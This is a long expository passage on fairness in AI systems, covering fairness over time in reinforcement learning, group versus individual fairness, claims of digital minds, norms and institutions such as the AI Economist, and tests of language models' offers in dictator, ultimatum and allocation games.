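Even without chance, when fairness is checked can matter. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, compare two plans for delivering 80,000 vaccine doses over four months. The first sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months, then 20,000 a month to country B for two months. The second sends 10,000 a month to each. Both countries end up with 40,000 doses, so the plans are equally fair if checked only at the end. But the smaller of the two countries' running totals, recorded at the end of each month, averages 15,000 under the first plan and 25,000 under the second.

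One can also check fairness at every step, or after some event, such as every millionth dose. Another version adds up how far each country is above or below the average over time, so that being ahead in one month can make up for being behind in another. In the first plan, B is behind by 10,000, 20,000 and 10,000 doses in the first three months and is never ahead.

Fairness over time is difficult for reinforcement learning, which normally trains on rewards for single steps. As with envy and guilt, judging each step separately is misleading when agents take turns. If A gets a doughnut at one step and B gets one at the next, the minimum payoff at each step is 0, so the minimums add up to 0, but the minimum of the agents' totals is 1. The sum of payoffs avoids this problem because it is the same whether payoffs are added first by step or first by agent. Welfare functions that give more weight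 to whoever has less generally cannot be split into separate steps this way.

The agent therefore also needs a memory. When two customers wait at a doughnut counter, the scene looks the same before each doughnut is served, so an agent that sees only the present can always serve A, always serve B or choose at random. Over 100 doughnuts, fair coin tosses leave an average gap of about 8 doughnuts between the customers. An agent that remembers who had the last one can alternate and leave no gap.

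Alamdari and colleagues proved that a finite memory is enough when the record of how each agent is doing can take only finitely many values and a machine with finitely many internal states can compute the current value. A running count of doughnuts fails this condition because it can grow without limit, but the count stays bounded in a run of fixed length.

Learning to use the memory is a separate problem. In one of their experiments, a shop bakes a doughnut at each of 100 steps and serves five customers, each at the counter only part of the time. The doughnut is wasted if the server picks someone who is absent. The best learner kept a tally and, after each real step, also worked out what would have happened with other tallies and learned from those imagined steps. It achieved a higher Nash product than a learner that kept the same tally but learned only from real steps. It also beat a network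 that had to learn what to remember.

For longer runs, *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes giving older rewards less weight. If the running total of past rewards shrinks by a tenth at each step and no reward exceeds 1, the total never exceeds 10, however long the run. But an agent passed over 50 steps ago has almost no claim left, because that step keeps only half a percent of its original weight. How quickly past unfairness should stop counting is a moral question, and the need to limit memory is a poor reason for choosing a particular rate.

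In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the full running totals and reward each step by how much it raises the welfare function. Suppose two users have totals of 10 and 2, and the generalized Gini weights are 0.8 for the lower total and 0.2 for the higher. One more unit raises welfare by 0.2 if the first user gets it and by 0.8 if the second does. Over a whole run, the rewards add up to the welfare of the final totals.

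This solves the problem of splitting up the welfare function, but it does not match the paper's stated aim. Siddique and colleagues argue for maximizing the welfare of the expected returns, because maximizing expected welfare cannot guarantee fairness. However, their step rewards train agents to maximize the expected welfare of the actual returns. The coin toss for 10 units scores higher on the welfare of expected returns than on expected welfare.

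One method leaves an existing policy unchanged and trains a second network to estimate how much future welfare each action will add. The agent multiplies the old policy's probability for each action by a factor that grows with this estimate. In a conservation task with otters and abalone, the method produced the highest minimum populations of all the methods tested.

The results were weaker in a harvesting task with four crops. One agent was trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, to maximize its total harvest. It collected 700 units but only 0.01 of its least-harvested crop. Adjusting its policy raised the total to 804 and the lowest crop to 0.03. Training from the start on the generalized Gini function gave a total of 483 but raised the lowest crop to 52. Adjusting a finished policy may therefore do little for a group that gets almost nothing under it. With the two other algorithms tested,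 however, even training from the start left the lowest crop close to zero.

### Individuals or groups

The "users" in that harvesting task are crops, and people would not ordinarily call it unfair to a crop if a robot picked more of another. Reuel and Ma point out that research on a single learner often treats fairness as a balance between objectives, whereas research on several agents treats it as a relation between users, who may be individuals or whole groups.

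Group averages can hide large differences within groups. If A and C form one group and B the other, the group averages are 6.5 and 6 in allocation 1, 5.5 and 6 in allocation 2, and 4.5 and 5 in allocation 3. The gap is 0.5 in all three, although A has 12 units and C has 1 in allocation 1. Only allocation 4 has no gap. If A and B form one group and C the other, the gaps in allocations 1 to 4 are 8, 4, 1 and 0.

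A rule that compares group averages makes sense when the complaint is about discrimination, that is, when some characteristic lowers people's rewards and should not. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, trained agents called Fair-PPO on this principle. Their penalty is

a·|gap in average past reward| + b·|gap in average predicted reward|,

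where both gaps are between agents with and without a sensitive characteristic. The first part corrects for what has already happened, and the second uses the learners' own estimates of what is to come. Training subtracts the penalty, times a constant, from the usual PPO objective. Other versions compare only agents who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as medical priority, or check whether each agent's reward would change if everyone's sensitive characteristic were reversed.

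In a harvesting game, half of the agents could move only every second turn. Several settings of a and b narrowed the gap between slow and fast agents but lowered total reward. In these runs the agents spent more time ripening berries, which helps others, and less time eating. Jiang and Lu's fair-efficient agents had the smallest gap between the two groups but also the most unequal individual rewards and the lowest average, because they ate the berries until few were left.

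The second test used a simulated hospital, where three learning agents assign escorts, wards and doctors to 300 patients a day. The penalty in this test compares patients with and without impaired mobility, and does not depend on the agents' own rewards. SOTO in the table is an earlier method, set here to favour a high Nash product.

| Method | Patients treated per day | Gap between patient groups |
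|---|---|---|
| PPO without penalty | 105.9 | 6.83 |
| Fair-PPO, a = 0.25, b = 0.25 | 105.7 | 6.98 |
| Fair-PPO, a = 0.25, b = 0.5 | 105.8 | 6.62 |
| Fair-PPO, a = 0.5, b = 0.25 | 68.7 | 5.31 |
| Fair-efficient | 223.2 | 11.76 |
| SOTO | 240.0 | 9.10 |

The setting with the smallest gap reduced it by 22 percent but treated 35 percent fewer patients than PPO. One other setting slightly widened the gap. SOTO had a larger gap than any version of Fair-PPO but treated more than twice as many patients. La Malfa and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between fairness and efficiency, but it also resembles the levelling-down problem, because the penalty is zero if both groups get nothing and an absolute gap tends to shrink when there is less to distribute. A patient with impaired mobility might reasonably prefer the hospital that treats 240 people a day, though the table does not show how many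 of those had impaired mobility.

### Whether an agent's reward is a claim

The hospital simulation measures fairness among patients and excludes the software that routes them. In the harvesting games, researchers compare the rewards of the artificial agents. Those rewards can stand for the interests of owners or users, or serve as a test case for a method. On their own, they are numbers used to adjust an agent's policy. If a reward were itself a claim on resources, a programmer could make an agent's claim ten times larger by changing one constant.

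An artificial agent would have its own claim to resources if it had interests that mattered morally. Shulman and Bostrom examine what would follow if some digital minds had such interests. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Nozick had called such a being a utility monster. Software might run thousands of times faster than a brain, live on much less, or feel pleasures without growing bored of them. If well-being consists in getting what one prefers, a designer could also create a mind that wants only for someone to press a red button once. Some theories do not count such preferences, and theories based on pleasure require the mind to be conscious.

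Suppose D joins A, B and C in dividing 12 units of a resource. Each unit produces 1 unit of well-being if A, B or C receives it, but 1,000 if D does. Maximizing total well-being gives D everything. Leximin applied to well-being gives D about 0.004 units and the others almost 4 each, while leximin applied to resources gives everybody 3.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom do not distinguish one being that outweighs a human from a large number of beings that do so collectively. They define super-beneficiaries as individuals, but the first route they describe is rapid copying, which makes no individual better at using resources. The difference hardly matters if the aim is the greatest total, but it matters a great deal if resources are shared equally. With equal shares, a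 single D gets 3 units however efficient it is, but if there are ten copies of D, each with an equal claim, A, B and C get 2.8 units between them.

Copying also creates practical problems for policies that many people already support. If the state pays everyone the same basic income and digital minds multiply quickly, the payment could fall below what a human needs to live. If it divides the money so that everyone benefits equally, most of it goes to the minds that are cheapest to run. Giving humans priority would avoid this, but Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other people and abusing animals. They propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever material they are made of.

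Shulman and Bostrom still think a compromise could satisfy both sides. If super-beneficiaries received 99.99 percent of a vastly larger stock of resources and humans 0.01 percent, a utilitarian would lose almost nothing, and humans could still be far richer than they are now. They also defend limits on copying, arguing that people would accept the same limits for themselves. If humans could produce a baby every few minutes, they argue, societies would probably require parents to set aside money for each child or would ration permits to have children. And if humans could duplicate themselves at will, a person who did so might have to share one vote with all the copies.

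## Fairness in the agent, in shared norms or in the allocating institution

Shulman and Bostrom defend limits on copying that would bind digital minds whatever those minds wanted. With most of the learning agents described so far, the designer instead changes what the agent wants and leaves the rules alone. Suppose a designer wants A, B and C to end up with (5, 5, 4), although A could take 12 units. The designer can train A to prefer (5, 5, 4). Or A may hold back because everyone in the group takes about 5 units and A has learned to do the same. Or an authority can tax away whatever A takes above 5, without making A any less selfish.

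### Fair agents among selfish ones

A fair agent will share even when nobody is watching. Rules cover only the cases somebody foresaw, and enforcing them requires somebody who can see what happened. If A finds a store of food that no rule mentions while B and C are out of sight, B and C will get a share only if A prefers to share. The guilty agents in Hughes and colleagues' button games shared their apples in a similar situation.

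Selfish agents can exploit fair ones. If half of a population always cooperates and half always defects in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, then under random pairing a cooperator earns 1.5 on average and a defector earns 3. If learners copy whichever strategy earns more, cooperation dies out.

Cooperators can protect themselves by recognizing defectors and defecting against them. If they recognize a defector with probability q and never mistake each other for defectors, they earn more than defectors when q exceeds 0.6 in a population that is half cooperators. If only a tenth of the population cooperates, q must exceed about 0.85. The fewer fair agents there are, the more reliably they must recognize defectors, so the first few need to be very well informed.

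*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) lists measures that have helped sustain cooperation in experiments with people. These include letting players talk, see who is trustworthy, pay to punish or shut out free riders, vote to exclude them, or sign contracts that enforce a minimum return. Votes and enforceable contracts are already small institutions, but an agent can take some of the other measures alone. In one of Hughes and colleagues' games, a single envious agent kept order by fining the others.

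Fair agents can clash if they disagree about what is fair, so they need a shared standard as well as good intentions. If A gathered 10 apples and B gathered 2, they may sincerely disagree about how to divide them. A thinks each should keep what it gathered, while B favours equal shares. A then claims 10 of the 12 apples and B claims 6, which adds up to 4 more than they have.

### Equal division as a convention

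The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996) that populations can learn a shared standard of fair division even if nobody in them cares about fairness. In his model, two agents divide a cake, here 12 units. Each states a demand without knowing the other's. If the demands add up to 12 or less, both get what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. Any two demands that add up to exactly 12 are stable, because neither agent can gain by changing its demand alone, so self-interest does not single out the equal split of 6 and 6.

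Skyrms supposed that agents from a large population meet at random and that demands which earn more become more common. Modest agents demand 4, fair agents demand 6, and greedy agents demand 8. A modest agent always gets 4. A fair agent gets 6 unless it meets a greedy one, so it averages 6·(1 − g), where g is the greedy fraction of the population. A greedy agent gets 8 when it meets a modest one and nothing otherwise, so it averages 8·m, where m is the modest fraction.

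1. Start with a third of each. Modest and fair agents both average 4 and greedy agents average 2.67, so the greedy ones become rarer.
2. With fewer greedy agents around, fair agents average more than 4. They now do better than both of the other types, and they spread.
3. Once everyone demands 6, a newcomer who demands 4 gets 4 and a newcomer who demands 8 gets nothing. Equal division is stable.

Populations do not always reach equal division. If half the agents are modest and half greedy, both types average 4, while a fair newcomer averages only 3 and dies out. The population therefore stays in this mixture, even though a third of the cake is wasted on average. A population that starts with 50 percent modest, 10 percent fair and 40 percent greedy agents moves toward the same mixture, because the fair agents average 3.6 and the others 4. When Skyrms simulated a cake of ten slices from random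 starting points, about 62 percent of the populations ended with equal division and the rest with some mixture of modest and greedy demands.

The trap weakens if agents tend to meet their own type. Suppose each agent meets its own type with probability r and a random partner otherwise. A fair newcomer in the stuck population now averages 3 + 6r, while the others still average 4, so fair agents can invade once r is above one sixth. This happens because fair agents do well with each other, while greedy agents get nothing from each other. In the simulations of *Fair Topologies* (2017), the two network features that most influenced fair behaviour were how far the social network divides into communities and how much it depends on a few hubs. In the foraging model of *Toward a Theory of the Evolution of Fair Play*, equitable sharing was especially beneficial when resources were large but hard to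 obtain.

Matching can also undermine fairness, for instance if greedy agents learn to seek out modest partners. Visible differences between agents make unfair conventions possible. Suppose tall agents demand 8 from short ones, and short agents demand 4 from tall ones. These demands use up the whole resource, and no agent gains by being the only one to change its demand. This convention is as stable as equal division, so a norm's spread is not evidence that it is fair.

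The economist Ken Binmore gives norms a larger role, most accessibly in *Natural Justice* (2005). Agents who interact repeatedly can sustain many different divisions, because each can punish the other by ceasing to cooperate. Binmore thinks that fairness norms evolved as a way to pick one of these divisions, and that people pick it using a rough version of the choice behind the veil of ignorance. They would agree on something like Harsanyi's greatest total if an outside power enforced the result, but none does. Suppose they agree that one role gets 9 units and the other 3, and toss a coin for the roles. The loser has reason to demand another toss, and nobody can make the loser accept the first. Only a deal that gives both agents equal gains will last, which is closer to Rawls.

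"Equal" here depends on a scale for comparing one person's gains with another's, and Binmore holds that culture supplies this scale. Over a long time the scale adapts until the norm gives people roughly what they would have got by bargaining, the division with the highest Nash product. Binmore accepts that the norm has by then lost its moral content. An old norm may therefore mostly reflect who had the better outside option.

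### The price of breaking a norm

Economists write the pull of a norm into an agent's utility as a charge for falling short of it. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, use a version with

u_i = x_i − γ_i·(c_i − c*)² if c_i < c*, and u_i = x_i otherwise,

where x_i is the agent's payoff, c_i is how much it cooperates, c* is the level that the norm requires and γ_i is how much the agent minds breaking norms. Let someone divide 10 units with a passive recipient under a norm of giving 5. The best gift is 5 − 1/(2γ), which is 3 units if γ is 0.25 and nothing if γ is 0.1 or less. If the norm falls to 3, the person with γ = 0.25 gives only 1, although no payoff has changed. An inequity-averse agent would not react at all, so moving the norm while holding the payoffs fixed can tell the two apart. Niszczota and Antoniou cite an experiment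 by the economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber in which behaviour followed changes in the norm while people's willingness to comply stayed the same.

An agent built on this formula is only as fair as its norm. If the norm is for short agents to concede 8 units to tall ones, the formula penalizes a short agent that insists on getting 6.

For an artificial agent that acts on someone's behalf, the relevant norm is what people expect of it. Niszczota and Antoniou measured these expectations with Krupka and Weber's method, in which participants rate how appropriate an action is and earn a bonus for matching the most common rating. In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated all eleven ways to divide £10 with a passive recipient. Half read that a person had chosen the division, and half that the person had left it to a language model. Both groups rated the equal split highest.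 But on a scale from −1 to 1, every division that gave the recipient £7 or less scored lower when the model made it. The gap was largest, at 0.21, when the recipient got £4.

Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people find low offers from a model less acceptable. But the rating of the equal split fell by 0.20, almost as much as the ratings of low offers, which weakens that conclusion. Part of the effect may be a dislike of handing the decision to a model, whatever it decides.

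In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to reject offers in the ultimatum game. They found it as appropriate for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf as for the person to do so. When a model made the offer, they rated rejecting low offers no differently, but they found it more appropriate to reject offers of more than half. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that a model should not be generous at the expense of the person it works for. An impartial agent would ignore whose money it was handing out, so people seem to want some partiality from a representative. The ratings come from two rich Western countries and record what people think others find appropriate, not what they would do.

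People can also learn a stricter standard of fairness from someone else. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught* (Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues, 2025), 200 Americans played the ultimatum game as responders, then answered offers on behalf of another player, the Teacher, and finally played for themselves again. After each decision for the Teacher, they saw what the Teacher would have preferred. One group's Teacher rejected most offers that gave it too little, while the other group's Teacher also rejected most offers that gave it too much.

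Before the lessons, participants rejected about 8 percent of offers that gave them 90 cents of a dollar. After the lessons, the rejection rate rose by 12 percentage points in the group whose Teacher disliked being ahead and fell by 3 points in the other group. The first group also came to rate such offers as less fair.

Zhang and colleagues compared seven models of how people learned. The best one had participants estimating the Teacher's envy and guilt weights, much as in the Fehr-Schmidt function. If the Teacher turns down 70 cents, then 70 − β·(70 − 50) must be below zero, so its guilt weight β exceeds 3.5. Anyone with that weight must also turn down 90 cents. A learner who merely memorized an answer for each offer could not draw this conclusion. (In Fehr and Schmidt's own units, which count the whole gap between the players, 3.5 becomes 1.75, far above the limit of 1 that they thought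 plausible.)

A second experiment tested this by giving no feedback on the most extreme offers. Afterwards the groups still differed by 12 points in how often they rejected 90 cents for themselves. But half of that difference arose because the other group now rejected such offers less often, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that that group's Teacher may have taught people to accept them. The model's weights estimate the Teacher's preferences, so the evidence that participants themselves changed comes from their rejections and ratings, recorded straight after the lessons.

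Skyrms's agents learn a norm from payoffs and Zhang's participants learn one from example, but neither can argue about it. In *Learning to Be Fair*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, agents that run on language models can. They have different roles, relationships and moral commitments, and in two scenarios they negotiate over resources, give each other verbal feedback and reflect on it. *Learning to Be Fair* then scores the results with standard measures of allocation. The simulation allows the study of procedure and satisfaction, which a list of payoffs leaves out. It is weaker evidence about where norms come from, because the models were trained on a great deal of human writing about fairness. If the agents settle on equal shares, they may be reproducing a convention from that writing rather than forming one.

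### Selfish agents under designed rules

An institution can work with agents whose motives nobody has checked, and its designer can change the rules without changing the agents. Rawls applied his principles to institutions, and engineers also build fairness in at this level. In *DECAF*, Kumar and Yeoh (2025) study systems where agents only report how much they value each resource and a central arbitrator learns to divide the resources fairly. One of their methods adjusts the output of existing valuation functions without needing to know how they work. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) adds fairness to such decisions without further training. Both methods depend on the agents' reports, and agents may gain by misstating their valuations.

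Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, tested the idea on taxes. Four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses, and some earn much more per house than others. Each agent maximizes its own utility, which rises ever more slowly with money and falls with work. A planner, which also learns, sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten tax years, and the revenue is divided equally among the agents. Training is unstable when the agents and the planner learn at once, so the agents first trained under random taxes, and the planner began to optimize only after they had adapted.

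The planner's goal was either average utility, with more weight on agents with lower incomes, or equality times productivity. Productivity is the total amount of money, and equality runs from 0, when one agent has everything, to 1. For three agents, this product equals the total minus half the sum of the gaps between all pairs, which is the earlier egalitarian formula with k = 0.5. It ranks allocation 3 first, with 13 against 12 for allocation 2. A gain for the best-off agent alone does not change the product.

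Zheng and colleagues compared the learned taxes with no tax, a simplified US federal income tax, and economist Emmanuel Saez's tax formula. With four agents, the learned taxes scored 8 percent higher than the Saez formula on weighted utility and 12 percent higher on equality times productivity. With ten agents in the same kind of world, the gains were 2 and 8.6 percent. In a simple economy that met the formula's assumptions, the planner learned nearly the same taxes as the formula produced.

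The formula did worse in the larger economy because it assumes that one agent's response to a tax does not affect the others. In one case, a higher tax on an income bracket that only the best builder reached also reduced the incomes of the two least skilled agents, because the builder bought less wood and stone from them.

High-earning agents also learned to lower their total tax by bunching their income into some years and earning little in others. The learned taxes still did better than the others, but in a simulation that collects every tax due. The first version of the work, *The AI Economist* (2020), includes a test with people recruited online. An AI-designed tax balanced equality and productivity about as well as the Saez formula in that test, losing the advantage it had in simulation, but it led to higher welfare when low earners were given more weight.

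Zheng and colleagues chose the planner's goal themselves, whereas Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, let the people under the rule choose. In each of ten rounds, one player receives 10 coins and three others receive between 2 and 10 each. All four decide how much to put into a common fund, which grows by 60 percent before a redistribution rule pays it out. The rival rules were the three ideals that Cappelen and colleagues had estimated among students.

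Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of 10 coins, and the others put in all of their 2. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6 coins. The table shows how each rule would divide the fund, and the share of votes the AI's rule won against each rival across all the endowments tested.

| Rival rule | Rich player gets | Each other player gets | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66% |
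| Libertarian: by amount put in | 8.0 | 3.2 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian: by fraction put in | 2.5 | 5.0 | 55% |

Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to play and vote like earlier participants, then trained the AI to find a rule that won the networks' votes. New groups of people played under two rules and voted for the one they wanted to play again. The AI's winning rule mostly paid players according to the fraction of their endowment they had put in, but returned almost nothing to those who put in less than about half. It also won 63 percent of votes against people trained and paid to redistribute the fund. It had no reliable lead over the liberal egalitarian rule when the endowments were most unequal.

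Voting raises the worry that a majority will exploit a minority, and in this experiment three players always faced a fourth who was at least as rich as they were. A second AI, trained on simulated players that maximized their earnings, favoured the three when endowments were unequal. The rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, and 57 percent of people preferred the rule trained on human behaviour. The majority had a reason not to exploit the rich player, because it needed that player's coins. A minority with nothing to withhold would not be protected in this way, and Koster and colleagues suggest building safeguards into the training objective.

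In the later common-pool study, the resource depended on the players. A planner divides a pool of up to 200 units among four people, who keep what they like and return the rest, which then grows by 40 percent. In the first experiment, 40 groups played up to 40 rounds under each of four planners. Equal shares encouraged free riding, and only 5 percent of those games ended with all four players still active. Shares in proportion to each player's last return permanently excluded anyone who returned nothing, and no game ended with all four active. An AI planner trained to maximize the players' total earnings produced about 150 percent more than the proportional rule. Its Gini index was also lower, at just over 0.2 against almost 0.4, although it was not trained for equality.

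The planner shared more equally when the pool was full and favoured reliable players when it was low. It cut off people who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer to draw them back in. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) condensed this into a simple rule in the preprint of the study, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*. The rule mixes equal and proportional shares, with a weight of (R/200)^22 on equal shares, where R is the size of the pool. The weight is 1 when the pool is full, 0.32 at 190 units and almost zero at 150.

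Players earned about as much under this rule as under the AI planner, and the earnings were more equal. Under a retrained planner they earned somewhat more, but less equally, and they still preferred the simple rule because they found it fairer and easier to understand. People evidently judge an institution partly by whether they can follow its reasons, which neither total earnings nor the Gini index measures.

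Weak rules have less effect. In *From self-interest to collective action*, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025) gave people a suggested amount to take from a shared resource. A low suggestion reduced what people took at first, but the effect soon faded.

Institutions may also change the agents under them. Dizaji (2024), in *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Evolution of Communication and Teaching*, extended the AI Economist to compare three governments that all collect taxes. Under the "libertarian" government, each of six agents decides how to invest its own taxes in growing resources. Under the "utilitarian" one, a planner decides for everyone, and under the third, the agents vote. The "libertarian" label is misleading, since Nozick would object to the taxes in all three. The agents earn more if they learn to use the same words for building materials, and they learned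 to do this fastest under the utilitarian government. Dizaji also estimated envy and guilt weights from the agents' rewards. As the agents' language converged, guilt rose in the version with teachers and students but fell in the version without them. Dizaji's earlier study had found more prosperity and less equality under the libertarian government. Dizaji ran each setting only once and calls the results tentative.

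### Telling them apart and combining them

One can find out where the fairness of an allocation comes from by changing the agents, the population they interact with or the rules, while holding the other two fixed. If A still leaves 4 units for C among strangers, with no authority and no chance of meeting again, the fairness comes from A. If copies of A divide equally in one population and unequally in another under the same rules, it comes from the norms. If purely selfish agents can replace A, B and C without making the allocation less fair, it comes from the institution.

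Existing studies make parts of this comparison. The guilty agents in the button games meet the first test, and Krupka and Weber's results with people come close to meeting the second. Zheng and colleagues' agents were selfish throughout, so the taxes imposed on them are the clearest case of a fair institution. The experiments with people are harder to assign because the players brought their own motives and habits. The rule designed for pure earnings-maximizers lost to one designed for human behaviour, so even an institution built to manage selfishness works better if it allows for how people actually behave.

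The approaches can support each other. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, each agent applies the maximin principle, which influences the norms that form from the agents' behaviour. Institutions can protect fair agents, as the common-pool planner did by briefly cutting off players who returned nothing. Fair preferences are still useful when the rules don't cover a behaviour. The high earners who shifted their income between tax years broke no rule, but an agent that cared what others received would have had a reason not to.

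## Whether language models have stable preferences over distributions

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Its developers then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, to follow instructions.

Unlike the learning agents described so far, a language model collects no apples or points during training. It may still have picked up a ranking of distributions from what people write about fairness, or from raters who like considerate answers. Or it may have no such ranking and give whatever answer usually goes with a question's wording. If it has a ranking, its choices should stay the same when the question is reworded or the game is replaced by another with the same payoffs.

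### Dividing a fixed sum

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other cannot stop them. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) tested ten openly available models as the first player. In its version, the second player may refuse the offer, but the first then keeps everything, so a selfish player has no reason to share. Most of the models often offered about half, whereas people give about 20 percent, and the size of the sum made no real difference. Gemma 3 offered nothing every time.

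Cook and colleagues then fitted the Fehr-Schmidt function, with random noise added, to the offers. The table gives the results for five models, converted from logarithms. Cook and colleagues call the weight on being ahead α and the weight on being behind β, which reverses the usual labels. The human weights are the averages from Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis.

| Model | Offer when advising | Offer when playing | Guilt (being ahead) | Envy (being behind) |
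|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 3.68 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 2.59 | 2.29 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 2.32 | 1.75 |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 1.48 | 1.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 0.17 | 3.30 |
| People | | | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Choices over a fixed sum cannot show whether a model would throw money away just to reduce its lead, which is what a guilt weight above 1 literally means. If p is the fraction offered, an offer below half is worse than an equal split by (2·guilt − 1)·(½ − p), and an offer above half is worse by (1 + 2·envy)·(p − ½). The probability of each offer depends only on these amounts divided by the noise, so doubling both amounts and the noise changes nothing. Many pairs of weights therefore fit equally well. For Phi 4, a guilt weight of 0.75 and an envy weight of 0.08, with a quarter of the noise, predict exactly the same choices as the published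 weights.

The choices show that most of these models have a guilt weight above one half, since otherwise they would tend to keep everything. Cook and colleagues conclude that the models are more averse to inequality than people are. The data support this for aversion to being ahead, since the average human guilt weight is only 0.33, but not for envy, the aversion to being behind.

The offers also depended on the model's role. Mistral Small 3.2 advised a player to give 6 percent. It offered 29 percent when the prompt addressed it directly as a player, and 51 percent when the prompt described players A and B and asked it to be A. An adviser has some reason to put a client first, and people seem to expect this of a model that acts for them. The difference between 29 and 51 percent is harder to justify, because only the description of the game changed.

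Some of the generosity may also be misplaced strategy. Phi 4 apparently mistook the game for the ultimatum game, in which a refusal leaves both players with nothing. It justified an offer of 40 percent by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 percent, which is true of the ultimatum game but irrelevant here.

### Offers that the other side can refuse

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested six models on the ultimatum game. They varied the sum from $10 to $10,000, whether the model was told it faced a person or another AI, and whether it played for itself or advised a person. They ran each combination 50 times. Average offers ranged from 7.5 percent of the sum for GPT-5 mini to 67.9 percent for Llama 3.2, a small model.

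Inequality aversion cannot explain an offer of 68 percent, because the offer leaves the proposer with less than the responder, and a responder who dislikes inequality would accept half. The models' explanations mostly mention the risk that the responder will refuse. Mistral 7B, for example, advised a person to keep $1 out of $10 and give the other $9 to an AI, so that the AI would be sure to accept. Such explanations are weak evidence of how a model arrived at its offer, but they suggest that the models favor offers likely to be accepted, even if the proposer keeps very little.

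The models' offers varied widely with the situation. According to the fitted lines, DeepSeek's model offered another AI 54 percent of $10 but only about 6 percent of $10,000, while it offered a person half at every stake. A larger Llama model offered about 92 percent of $10 when playing for itself against an AI and 20 percent when advising a person.

A player with fixed preferences could reasonably do some of this. A responder who turns down 6 percent of $10 may well accept 6 percent of $10,000, so a selfish proposer should offer a smaller share when the stakes are high. The risk of refusal also explains how stakes can matter here when they made no difference in the dictator game. Gemma 3, which gave nothing as a dictator, offered 23 percent on average when the other side could refuse, as a selfish player might. But when Gemma 3 advised a person facing an AI, its suggested offer rose from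 nothing at $10 to about 86 percent at $10,000, which the risk of refusal can't plausibly explain.

### Dividing things among other people

When a model divides things among others, it has nothing to gain and the recipients cannot refuse. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) tests four models from 2024 on ten problems that people had answered in an earlier study. In one problem, the model divides three goods and 5 units of money among three people who value the goods differently.

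| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If each person gets the good with their own number and person 2 also gets the money, everyone ends up with 45. In the earlier study, 55 percent of people proposed this division. GPT-4o proposed it in 8 percent of its answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2 percent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 never did. In another problem, about a third of people chose the only perfectly equal division. GPT-4o chose it once in a hundred tries, and the other models never chose it.

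Hosseini and Khanna then offered the models a short menu of possible divisions. GPT-4o chose the equal one more than 60 percent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than 70 percent of the time in four of them. Both still mostly chose the most equal option when the others were made much more unequal. Gemini and Llama hardly ever picked the most equal option. GPT-4o and Claude probably gave their earlier answers because they had trouble finding equal divisions. In their explanations, they described handing out goods one at a time to whoever valued them highly, which seldom leads to equal totals.

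Over the same period, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, asked three of these models to divide goods "fairly" in many randomly generated problems. The models achieved between 92 and 94 percent of the greatest possible total. Cookson and colleagues also scored how close each division came to being envy-free up to one good. GPT-4o scored 35 percent, Claude 36 percent and Gemini 17 percent. Divisions that maximize the Nash product always meet that standard, and they achieved 86 percent of the greatest total on the same problems.

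The models may again have allowed envy because they were unable to limit it. Maximising total value takes one comparison per good, since each good goes to whoever values it most, while limiting envy requires comparing whole bundles, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Cookson and colleagues tested this by restating the envy condition as a pure mathematics problem, with no mention of fairness or dividing goods. In the original problems, the models' scores for limiting envy fell as some agents came to value everything more highly than others did, because maximising the total then gives those agents nearly everything. The scores of GPT-4o and Gemini stayed steady on the mathematical version but still fell when the same condition was presented as a definition of fairness. So GPT-4o and Gemini could limit envy better than they had in the original problems, and something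 in the request for a fair allocation drew them towards the total. Claude favoured the total under every wording.

Some changes of wording had almost no effect. The models divided heirlooms among siblings much as they divided machines among teams in a company. This is consistent with a ranking that ignores irrelevant detail, although need or family history might have mattered if the prompts had included more about them.

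### Models matched with people

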